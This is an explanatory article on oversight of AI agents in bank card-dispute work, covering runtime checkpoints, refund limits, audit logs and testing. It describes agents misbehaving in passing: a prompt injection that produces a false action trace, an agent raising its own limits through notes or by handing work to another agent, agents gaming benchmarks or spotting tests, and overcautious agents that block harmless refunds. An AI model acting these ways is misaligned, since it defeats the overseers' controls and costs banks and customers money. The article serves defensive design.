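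In the disputes team, the agent can request a refund, the clerk can approve it and the payment system can execute it. This works only if the agent can't alter the refund after the clerk approves it. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs who keep the approval outside the agent and tie it to the exact amount, recipient and account. If a clerk approves $400 to one card, the payment system would reject $440, or $400 to a different card. It should also accept each approval only once, or the agent could trigger the same refund twice.

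The $50 threshold removes some of this separation, because the manager who set it has in effect approved every small refund in advance. That may be reasonable for one refund, but the threshold doesn't limit how many the agent makes.

### When the second check uses the same model

To save staff time, the bank could replace the clerk with a second agent that reviews the first one's requests. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same file, whatever misleads the first will probably mislead the second, even though their duties are formally separate.

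As an invented example, suppose the first agent misreads the evidence in 2% of cases and the reviewing agent misses one in ten of these errors. The bank then pays 0.2% of refunds wrongly. If the reviewer shares the first agent's weaknesses and misses eight in ten, the figure rises to 1.6%, and the reviewer has removed only a fifth of the errors. A reviewer's miss rate on ordinary test cases can therefore be misleading, and the bank needs to know how often the reviewer misses the errors that this particular agent makes.

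Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) lists it among the risks that financial institutions should mitigate when they use agents. Telling the second agent to act as a sceptical auditor might help a little, but it would still have the same gaps in its knowledge. Using a model from another company would probably make the errors more varied, though both models could still accept the same forged receipt. I think the bank would gain more by giving the second check different evidence. For example, ordinary software could check the bank's own transaction records to see whether a merchant charged twice.

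Separation of duties also relies on the threat of punishment. A clerk who helps a colleague steal risks her job and a criminal record, so a thief may struggle to find an accomplice. Agents face no such risk, and a single malicious instruction in a case file could steer two agents that both read it.

The separation also fails if both agents log in to the payment system with the same account, because the system can't distinguish the requester from the approver and so can't enforce the rule.

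### Acting on somebody else's authority

Unlike a clerk, who has her own limit, an agent usually acts for other people, who may have different limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent serving a bank's customers should have authority for an action only if the customer has authorised it, the bank's representative is allowed to take it, and the task requires it.

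Suppose a cardholder disputes a $180 charge and the clerk on the case may refund up to $500. The agent could then refund at most $180, and only to that card, even if its credential would allow more. A junior clerk couldn't use the agent to exceed her refund limit. The agent also couldn't act on any other customer's account, because no other customer has authorised anything in this case.

A recent incident outside banking shows what can happen without such a check. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it, so the agent was able to cancel the place of the member ahead of him. It couldn't undo the cancellation. The commentary warns that a brokerage has the same weakness if it displays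 order limits on a screen but doesn't enforce them. The payment system should therefore check each of the disputes agent's refunds against the case, even if the harness has already done so.

### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, has backed a more complete scheme. On 3 July 2026 it published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means the period when the agent is working. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed the approach with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a prediction of what future guidance will contain.

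SAFR addresses a gap in timing. Banks check a model before they deploy it and audit the results afterwards, but they may have no check at the moment when an agent acts. SAFR puts one between the agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that share a single record, called the governance envelope. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, gives further details of what they contain. If the disputes agent wanted to refund a $40 taxi fare that appears twice on a statement, the process would run like this:

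1. **The agent declares the action.** The envelope contains what the agent intends to do (refund $40 to the card in the case), why (the taxi firm charged twice) and the supporting evidence. It also includes an action trace, which lists the agent's tool calls, the data it retrieved and the checks it made.
2. **The checkpoint identifies the agent.** It compares the agent with its entry in the bank's registry before it evaluates anything else. An unregistered agent would get no further.
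3. **The checkpoint retrieves the relevant controls.** The controls repository is the bank's rulebook, which draws on regulations, internal policies, product rules and the customer's own instructions. Some controls have exact answers, such as whether $40 is within the limit. Others, such as whether the evidence is good enough, often give only a probability.
4. **The disposition engine chooses an outcome.** It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. Five factors affect the choice: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.
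5. **The audit log records the decision.** Each entry includes the envelope, the authority the agent was acting under, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it. New entries can only go at the end, and any tampering leaves evidence.

Under the bank's rules, the $40 refund would go through automatically. The engine would deny the request if the agent named a different card, and escalate it if the cardholder had already received three refunds that week. "Observe" isn't much use for refunds, because the money has gone by the time anyone looks, but it could suit an action that is easy to undo, such as adding a note to a case.

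The white paper also criticises how institutions escalate now. Boksic quotes it as describing "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. An escalated refund should therefore go to a named clerk with a time limit, then to her supervisor if she doesn't answer. The harness shouldn't treat silence as approval, but it can't leave the request waiting forever, because the bank has legal deadlines for resolving disputes.

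### Can the checkpoint trust what it reads?

A checkpoint that relies on the envelope depends partly on the agent's own report of what it did. The white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but consistent action trace. For example, a fraudster's letter might lead the agent to report that it compared two taxi charges when it opened only one.

Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with a separate record of the agent's traffic. His company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, so he stands to gain from this advice, but the reasoning is sound. The harness already has a record of which files the agent opened, and could reject an envelope that lists any others.

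Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. With native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway receives the actual request, so it needn't rely on the agent's description of the amount or the account. But it may not get the evidence behind the request, which a bank needs to judge whether a refund is justified. For payments, a bank would do well to use both.

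Even if the envelope is accurate, the decision can be wrong when the evidence is weak, and a model that judges the evidence at the checkpoint can make the same mistake as the agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell from a checkpoint what the agent is allowed to do. It proposes a written profile that sets out the agent's scope and how well the evidence supports it. The checkpoint would still be needed to enforce that scope. If the bank bought its disputes agent from a supplier, it could ask for both and check that they match.

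### Who decides what in current deployments

Banks seem to be giving agents authority over routine work first. The FSB's June draft reported that banks were progressing rapidly with AI in operations and risk management, but were more cautious about core financial decisions in customer-facing work.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists the areas where firms have applied SAFR. In payments and treasury operations, agents can carry out routine transactions within mandates set in advance, so the institution decides which transactions are routine and the agent acts on each one. In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments within narrow boundaries. In client engagement, they draft material for staff to use. MAS says these uses bring benefits such as greater efficiency and faster compliance reviews,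 but it helped write the framework, so these claims need independent confirmation.

The white paper's examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Only OCBC and Bank of Singapore are banks, so most of the examples may be more relevant to payment networks and insurance than to running customers' accounts.

In May, the chief executive of DBS, another Singaporean bank, said it was trying out agents for complex workflows in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere, according to The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*. The bank's legal and compliance teams use AI models and agents to detect fraud in real time and to draft reports of suspicious transactions. Other systems negotiate standard terms with suppliers and sort corporate clients by money-laundering risk. A person could still decide whether to file a drafted report,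 but a system that sorts clients may determine how closely the bank watches them. The article doesn't explain who makes the final decision in either case.

DBS also says its AI projects created S$1 billion of value last year. This is the bank's own figure and covers all its AI work, so it doesn't show how much its agents contributed or how often they were wrong.

JPMorgan Chase says its own controls escalate higher-risk actions, which fits the same general approach. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, says in The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’* that many banks are still running their AI pilots in controlled environments. He considers it harder to put agents into regulated work, where their output can change a customer's risk rating.

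### The card-dispute agent, action by action

Since the published accounts give so few details, the disputes bank has to work out its own settings. IMDA's framework bases an agent's risk on factors that include what it can do, whether its actions are reversible and how autonomous it is. The bank can apply these factors to each action separately, and also consider the amount of money:

| Action | Access | Setting | Escalation trigger | Reason |
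|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Read-only credential for the open case | Runs at once | The agent needs another customer's records | Reading changes nothing, but wider access could expose private data |
| Draft a reply | Can save a draft but not send it | Runs at once, and a clerk sends the letter | The reply refuses a claim or admits fault, so a senior clerk reviews it | Staff can correct a draft but can't take back a letter |
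| Refund $40 | Refund tool that accepts only the card in the case | Runs at once | The merchant has contested the claim, or the refund would exceed a cumulative limit | Reviewing every small refund may cost more than it saves |
| Refund $4,000 | Can write a recommendation but can't pay | Blocked by a hard limit. A clerk enters the refund and a second person releases it | Always | One careless approval could lose too much |
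| Close an account | Can file a request but has no closure tool | An account manager decides | Always | Closure could cut a customer off from her wages and regular payments |
| Change its own limits | None | Blocked by a hard limit | Any attempt alerts the security team and returns the agent to the approval setting | A limit that the agent can raise offers no protection |

The harness can test most of these triggers without relying on the agent's judgement. It can check whether the merchant has responded, though not whether the response is convincing. Refusals are harder to detect, because a letter can reject a claim without using the word "refuse". The bank could require the agent to choose an outcome from a fixed list before it drafts the letter, and send every case without a refund to a senior clerk.

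Refunds between $50 and $500 go to the clerk, as before. The $4,000 refund needs a stronger barrier than an approval prompt because people often approve requests they should refuse. If the clerk has to enter the payment herself, she at least has to look at the amount and the account. The second person should open the evidence too, or she will only be checking that the clerk entered the payment correctly.

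An agent that can't close accounts still needs a way to respond quickly if a thief is using a card. The bank could give it a tool that blocks the card for a day and lets the cardholder or a clerk lift the block. A mistaken block could still leave a traveller unable to pay for her hotel, so the agent could block the card immediately if the cardholder reports the theft through her banking app, but ask a clerk first if the report arrives by letter.

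An agent might change its limits without touching the official settings. It could edit a file of standing instructions, leave a misleading note for its next session, or pass the job to another agent with wider access. The bank therefore needs to keep the agent's limits in systems the agent can't write to, and apply them to any agent that works on the same case.

The agent may still have useful evidence about its limits, for example that clerks approve nearly every $60 refund for a duplicate charge, so the bank can let it propose a change. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a process for risk rules that begin as a conversation. Software turns the proposal into an exact rule, validates it and runs it in shadow mode, where it has no effect on real transactions. The rule goes live only after these steps, and the operator can still roll it back. The disputes bank should also require a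 manager's approval before the rule takes effect. A fraud detection agent could use the same process to propose new detection rules for analysts to accept or reject.

Changes other than a new model should also prompt a review of these settings. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* argues that a fixed schedule of reviews is not enough, and calls for a new authorisation whenever the workflow or the controls of a connected outside service change. If a supplier updated the refund tool so that it accepted any card, the $40 row would no longer be safe, even though nobody had changed the agent.

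### How small refunds add up

A clerk who can refund up to $50 without asking can do limited damage in a day because each case takes her several minutes. An agent is much faster. Suppose a customer discovers a sentence that makes the agent refund any charge under $50, and posts it online on a Friday night. Over the weekend, 200 people an hour use it to claim $48 each. By the end of Sunday, the agent has paid 9,600 refunds worth $460,800, all to the right cards and below the threshold.

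A cumulative limit caps the total that an agent can pay over a period or to one customer. Suppose the agent normally pays about $12,000 a day in small refunds, and $1,200 in its busiest hour. The bank could set four limits on refunds made without approval:

| Limit | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per case | A $180 dispute split into four refunds of $45 | A customer who opens a new case each time |
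| $100 per customer in 30 days | A customer who makes repeated small claims | Many customers who claim once each |
| $2,000 an hour in total | A sudden rush of claims | A smaller increase that lasts all day |
| $18,000 a day in total | A sustained increase | A small, steady loss |

The hourly limit would stop the weekend's losses after 41 refunds, about 12 minutes after they began, or sooner if the agent had also paid genuine claims in that hour. If the limit then resets each hour, the agent will pay another $2,000 every hour until it reaches the daily limit, and could lose $36,000 over the weekend. If the first breach instead returns the agent to the approval setting until a manager has investigated, the loss stays below $2,000, provided clerks don't approve the same bad claims.

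The stricter response delays genuine refunds, and somebody could trigger it to cause disruption. The bank would need a clerk on call at weekends, or a queue that puts urgent cases first. It also has to set the limit somewhat above the level of its busiest normal hour, or the limit will trip after every public holiday. But a higher limit means the bank can lose more before anyone looks.

The payment system, or a service that every copy of the agent has to use, should keep the running total instead of the model. The model could lose count in a long session, and another copy of the agent would have no record of what the first had paid.

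Even a shared total can fail if two copies read it at the same moment. Suppose a customer has received $60 of her $100 allowance and two copies of the agent, working on separate claims from her, each request $40. Both read a total of $60, which leaves room for $40, so she receives $140. The design in *Context Is Not Authority* avoids this by placing a hold on the money, confirming the hold and giving final authorisation before executing the transaction. The first request would bring the customer's total to $100, and the second would go to a clerk. Afterwards, the system reconciles its records with what happened, so the bank could release the hold if a payment failed.

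The total should include every way the agent can give money away. If it counts refunds but not waived fees or goodwill credits, an agent that has reached the refund limit could offer the customer a credit for the same amount.

Cumulative limits work best against fast losses. If the agent pays 400 refunds a day, averaging $30, and 2% are wrong, the bank loses $240 a day, or about $87,600 a year, without coming near the hourly or daily limit. To find such a loss, someone has to check refunds that looked normal when the agent paid them.

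## How can autonomy settings be tested and audited?

An auditor who looks into a wrong refund needs to find out whether the right person approved the right autonomy setting, whether that setting was in force when the agent acted, and whether it worked.

An audit should check separately whether a limit is in force, whether it works, and whether it is still right, because a bank can get two of these right and fail on the third. Suppose a manager approves a $50 limit on the refunds an agent can issue without a clerk's review. If a programmer raised the limit to $500 for a test and never changed it back, the approved limit isn't in force, and the bank needs tighter control over who can change settings. If the limit is in force but clerks approve every larger refund without reading it, the limit doesn't work, and the bank needs better review. If the limit works as intended but is wrong because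 nobody recalculated it after the agent's error rate rose, the bank needs a new calculation.

A settings file is weak evidence that a limit is in force, because another policy may override it, as can happen in Claude Code. The bank can test the limit more directly by having a program request a $501 refund on a test account every night. The $500 hard limit should block the request, and staff need to know before morning if it doesn't.

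### The record of one refund

Suppose the agent requests a $320 refund for a hotel booking that the cardholder says she cancelled. A clerk approves it, and a month later the hotel proves that she stayed. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor would need roughly these entries:

| Entry | In this case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The disputes agent's own account, acting for a named clerk | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
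| Versions | The exact model release, prompt 41, refund tool 12 | Can the bank rerun the case on the same system? |
| Settings in force | Settings 18: approval above $50, hard limit at $500 | Did the approved limits apply? |
| Instruction | "Deal with the hotel case" | What did the clerk authorise? |
| Evidence | The cardholder's letter and her booking, as the agent received them | What did the agent have, and what did it lack? |
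| Tool call | Refund $320 to the card in the case, at 14:02 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Rule or reviewer decision | The approval rule matched, so the harness held the call | Which control dealt with the request? |
| Approver | The clerk, what her screen displayed, and her approval six seconds later | Did a person have a fair chance to refuse? |
| Result | The payment reference and the amount paid | What happened to the money? |

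In this case the limit was approved and in force, but six seconds is too short for a clerk to open the evidence. The auditor should also notice that the file contained nothing from the hotel, so even a careful clerk might have approved the refund.

The agent needs its own identity for any of this to be reliable. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, warns that when an agent logs in as a person, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them acted. If the disputes agent used the clerk's login, the record would show her both requesting and approving the $320.

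Cheng and colleagues propose recording much the same information about an agent. The system should store the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration before it starts, then its tool calls, escalations, approvals and overrides until it finishes or somebody stops it. The starting configuration is easy to leave out, and nobody can reliably recreate it afterwards.

The approver's entry may also have legal weight. In its response to the FSB, EthicAI, a British firm that assesses how organisations use AI, describes draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. Under that guidance, a company would have to document how a person took part in each decision. If the person only endorsed the machine's output, the regulator would treat the decision as solely automated, and the customer would gain further rights in cases such as credit decisions.

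### Versions and protected logs

The entry "settings 18" is useful only if the bank has kept a copy of those settings. Each change should therefore create a new numbered version that records the date, author, reason and approver, and old versions should stay readable. Prompts and tools should be versioned the same way. The model is harder to track because a supplier may replace it without changing the product's name. If the supplier doesn't provide an exact release number, the bank can run the same few dozen test cases every day and investigate when the results shift.

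The log needs protection from the agent, and from staff who might want to hide a mistake. One method is to link the entries by having the software calculate a short fingerprint for each one from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes $320 to $32 in an entry, the recalculated fingerprints for that entry and every later one will no longer match the stored ones. A person who controls the whole log could replace the stored fingerprints too, so the bank should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the team, such as its external auditor.

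*Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for agents. Its design comes from the public logs that track websites' security certificates, and it is meant to prove that nobody has rewritten, reordered or selectively deleted an agent's history. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit, not a standard.

Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every action. The bank can detect many false or missing entries by comparing the log with the payment system's records each night. A payment without a log entry means that the agent, or someone using its credential, has bypassed the harness.

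### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If an auditor asked the agent why it requested the refund, a fluent answer would be no better evidence than the explanation Replit's agent gave after deleting the database.

Cheng and colleagues want the record to include "reasoning traces", the text a model writes while working towards an action. These are worth keeping because they are written before the action and may show which document misled the model. I would still check what they suggest before treating it as a finding.

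The bank can test an agent's explanation by changing the evidence. If the agent attributes the refund to the cancellation email, a tester can remove the email and run the case again on the same versions. If the agent still requests $320, the email probably wasn't decisive. The tester would have to repeat each run, with and without the email, several times because the same model can respond differently to the same file.

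### Tests of the agent, the clerks and the stop control

To test a setting, the bank needs cases in which the agent should stop. These might include a $180 dispute that the agent could split into four refunds, a file with two contradictory receipts, a letter with a hidden instruction, and a login that expires while a colleague's credential is available in a shared folder. The tester should score the agent's tool calls rather than its account of them.

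It helps to run each case with the harness's checks on and then, in an isolated copy, with them off. If the agent requests $620 and the harness blocks the request, the system passes, but the bank learns that the system depends on a single safeguard.

Harmless cases matter as much as dangerous ones, because an agent that stopped at everything would pass all the tests above. The most informative harmless cases closely resemble a dangerous one. For example, one refund claim might show the same taxi fare charged twice, and another might show two equal fares for the journeys out and back. An agent that refunds the duplicate and questions the other claim is probably using the evidence. If it stops at both, it may be cautious about all taxi claims, whatever the evidence.

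The bank tests its clerks by occasionally putting an invented bad refund in a clerk's queue, connected to a payment tool that does nothing, and recording whether she refuses it. Anthropic tested people in a similar way with its swapped commands. These seeded requests should be rare and spread across the day, because a clerk who sees one every ten minutes will be unusually alert. Staff should know that the bank does this, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, clerks may protect themselves by refusing good refunds.

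A drill of the stop control should measure the time from the first alarm to the last payment, including the time it takes to find someone with the authority to stop the agent on a Sunday night. If fraudsters are claiming $48 from the agent 200 times an hour, taking 25 minutes to stop it costs $4,000. The drill should also show whether payments already in the queue still go out and whether a scheduled job restarts the agent.

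Certavixx Technologies, a Dubai firm whose founder has designed his own scheme for assuring agents, argued in its response to the FSB that strength elsewhere can't make up for an untested emergency stop. EthicAI also suggests "AI-off" drills, in which staff do the work without the system. This would show whether the disputes bank still has enough clerks who know how to investigate a claim.

US agencies have begun to recommend similar tests in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, the national standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. (Federal agencies now have to call AI "super intelligence".) The practices include running drills and having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use. AI attackers should be used only where an action outside their scope couldn't harm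 a critical system, so the disputes bank would test on a copy of its payment system.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes two further recommendations. Organisations can plant "canaries", bait that reveals when an agent has gone out of bounds. The bank could create a false customer record that no case requires, and investigate any agent that opens it. After an incident, staff should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown work before they restart the agent.

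### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system that was tested, so the changes that prompt a review of the agent's authority should also prompt new tests. Certavixx's list of such events also includes a change of purpose and an incident at a shared supplier.

Even a small edit can affect cases that seem unrelated. If the bank added "be concise" to the prompt, the agent might stop asking about family purchases. Automated cases take little effort to repeat, so the bank may as well run all of them after every change to the model, prompt or tools. It also needs to repeat the seeded tests when the approval screen changes or the clerks' workload rises.

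Live monitoring can't replace validation, which is an independent judgement of whether the system is fit for its purpose. Certavixx complains that firms present monitoring dashboards as validation. A dashboard might show that the agent asks for approval 12% of the time, but somebody still has to work out whether those are the right cases.

### Four rates and how they mislead

| Rate | Definition | How it can look good for a bad reason |
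|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through | The reviewer blocks nearly everything |
| False-block rate | Share of harmless actions that a reviewer stops | The reviewer blocks almost nothing |
| Escalation rate | Share of all actions that go to a person | The rate falls because the agent has stopped asking when it should |
| Override rate | Share of the agent's proposals that a person rejects or changes | The rate is low because the person isn't reading them |

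Test results should include both the miss rate and the false-block rate, but even together these don't show what share of blocked requests are harmless, which also depends on how rare bad requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund requests are wrong. A reviewer with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate stops 90 wrong requests and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of the stopped requests are harmless, so a clerk who handles them may soon start approving them without checking.

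The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. If a clerk rejects 1% of refunds, she may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. But if she caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 7.4% of the agent's requests would be wrong, and 6.4% would go out as bad refunds. The bank can tell these situations apart with seeded requests, because it already knows which ones she should refuse.

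For the same reason, the bank can't calculate a miss rate from its ordinary logs. A missed refund looks like any other approved refund until somebody examines it. The bank has to estimate the rate from seeded cases or from a careful second review of a random sample.

### How many cases are enough?

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overeager actions, about nine misses in 52 cases, had a plausible range of 9% to 30%. That range is a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

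(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96.

A small test is even less useful for comparing versions. Suppose a new reviewer missed four of a fresh set of 52 actions, a miss rate of 8% compared with the old reviewer's 17%. The new reviewer might still be no better, because the interval for the difference runs from 22 points better to three points worse.

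Tests with no failures also prove less than they appear to. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%, as in the earlier sampling example. A system with a perfect score in 300 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about ten bad refunds a day if it handled 1,000. After a perfect score, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

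The next table shows roughly how many randomly chosen refunds the bank would have to check to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below a given level. In the earlier calculation, the $50 threshold made sense at the 2.2% level.

| Errors found | To show a rate below 2.2% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 215 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 285 | 630 | 6,300 |

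The bank could therefore justify its refund threshold with a few days' work, but showing that the error rate is low enough for changes to the ledger would take thousands of checks. It has to choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 cases and rewords each ten times, she has 300 tests, but if the agent treats every version of a case alike, she has only 30 real trials. Even if the agent passes them all, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%. An overall score can also hide how few tests cover a particular risk. If only 12 of 300 tests contain hidden instructions and the agent resists all of them, it could still fall for about one in five such attacks.

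Seeded tests of clerks have the same limits. If a clerk refuses 18 of 20 bad requests, her catch rate is plausibly between 70% and 97%. Even the low end is above the 51% that a reviewer had to catch in the ledger example for approval to be worth having. If 2.2% of refunds are wrong, the refund limit would be between about $46 and $64, a narrower range than one might expect from so small a test. So the bank may learn more from measuring the agent's error rate accurately than from seeding hundreds of requests.

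### When test cases don't resemble real ones

These calculations account for chance, but not for test cases that differ from real use. The people who write the cases tend to include failures they have already seen or can imagine, and cases drawn from past incidents cover only those that somebody noticed. Test letters also usually contain one clear problem, while a real cardholder may dispute three charges, enclose the wrong receipt and mention a divorce. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

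The bank's tests can become less reliable if staff adjust the prompt every time the agent fails a case, because after several rounds the prompt suits the test cases better than real letters. To prevent this, the bank should hold back a set of cases that the prompt's writers never see. It should also replace some cases every month with recent disputes, after removing personal details.

Lassiter and Bent found no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and have started a public one. They also cite work by Kapoor and colleagues on agents that exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, which evaluations seldom detect. For example, a disputes agent might pass every "should stop" case by recognizing the merchant's name, because the tester used the same one in all of them.

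### Autonomy certificates

A bank that buys an agent would like somebody else to have tested it. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. A government body, a nonprofit organisation or a company could issue it:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent will act at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which make a similar argument that a system is safe in its setting.
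2. The issuer runs its own private tests to check the developer's claims.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate. If not, the developer can revise the agent or the case and resubmit it.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent, so that other developers and their agents can read it.
5. If the model, tools or environment changes, the developer has to renew the certificate. A minor change could go through a faster check.

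To decide which level to claim, the developer can use what Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation, which adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark. In the first round with help, a user approves or rejects actions, as at level 4. In the next, the user also gives advice, as at level 3. Later rounds add more help, and every contribution is logged. An agent that belongs at level 1 would need five rounds, so the tester can save time by starting at the level she expects.

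Suppose the disputes agent resolves 88% of test cases correctly on its own, 93% with approvals and 97% with advice. It would be a level 3 agent if the pass mark were 95% and a level 4 agent if it were 90%, so the certificate would have to state the pass mark. Even then, a missed $10 refund and a wrong $4,000 payment would each count as one error in the score.

The autonomy case is supposed to show that an agent won't exceed a given level of autonomy. This test can't show that, because it measures how much autonomy the agent could manage. An agent that needs approvals to do well may still act without them if nothing prevents it. I think an issuer would have to test the harness too, by checking that refused actions don't run.

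Certificates could still help screen suppliers. The rule that any change of tools invalidates the old result is good, and a bank could put it in a contract today.

### The assurance firms' objections

According to EthicAI, certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, but doesn't test whether the oversight of a specific model works. A certified supplier could still sell an agent whose users approve its actions without reading the prompts.

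EthicAI also objects to how the FSB draft treats agents that a bank has certified internally for a permitted scope. Staff may gradually use such an agent for other work, leaving the certification out of date. A bank can catch this by comparing the certified scope with the logs. If the disputes agent is approved for card refunds and the log shows it waiving overdraft fees, the bank should stop that use or assess it properly.

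Both firms mainly complain that the FSB describes good controls without explaining how to verify them. EthicAI wants banks to measure oversight by its results for customers and, in critical work, to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Certavixx wants a written case for each high-risk system before deployment and a traceable record that its controls operated. It would also name a few faults that nothing else can offset, such as unrestricted access to customers' money or a missing audit trail.

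Both firms have a commercial interest. EthicAI provides assurance, and Certavixx would benefit if regulators adopted its founder's scheme. More documentation doesn't necessarily make a bank safer, and a small bank could spend its whole budget on evidence files. But the firms' central objection is right, because a bank can require clerks to review every refund without knowing whether they catch anything. Banks don't need an outside firm to check this. EthicAI itself accepts that internal auditors could do it, and a seeded test of 20 requests would cost the disputes bank very little. Both firms were commenting on the June draft, so some of their criticisms may not apply to the October text.

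### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST, the US standards institute, is doing the most active public standards work that a bank could draw on. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers international standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work isn't binding but often influences supervisors and purchasing requirements.

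On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, so a bank can use the principles as a checklist now but can't yet buy a product certified against them.

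Guidance on logs is at an earlier stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will examine how logging should change for AI and could then update its log-management guide. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. An unauthorised payment can qualify. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, because the agencies count those as instructed. That suits research on agents that break limits on their own, but a bank using the definition for its own reports would miss refunds that fraudsters obtained through prompt injection. The bank should count both kinds of incident, along with near-misses such as the $620 request that the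 harness refused. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy them.

### What developers disclose

Until there are standards to certify against, a buyer depends heavily on what the developer publishes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each, including how it asks for approval and whether a user can stop it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

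According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no outside testing for 23. Nine of the agents had published capability scores, often without matching safety information. A buyer may therefore learn how many tasks an agent can complete but not how often it exceeds its instructions.

Missing information in the Index doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and correspondence, and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index also leaves out agents built for one field, so a specialist supplier of banking agents might disclose more or less than the companies it covers. Some entries will be out of date.

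Business platforms typically had autonomy level 1 or 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale while a user was setting up an agent, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, started by events with no person involved. A demonstration in which the agent waits for each instruction may therefore show very little about how it will behave once incoming letters trigger it. Before signing the contract, the bank should ask to test the agent in the form it will run, with the bank's own cases and a working stop control.
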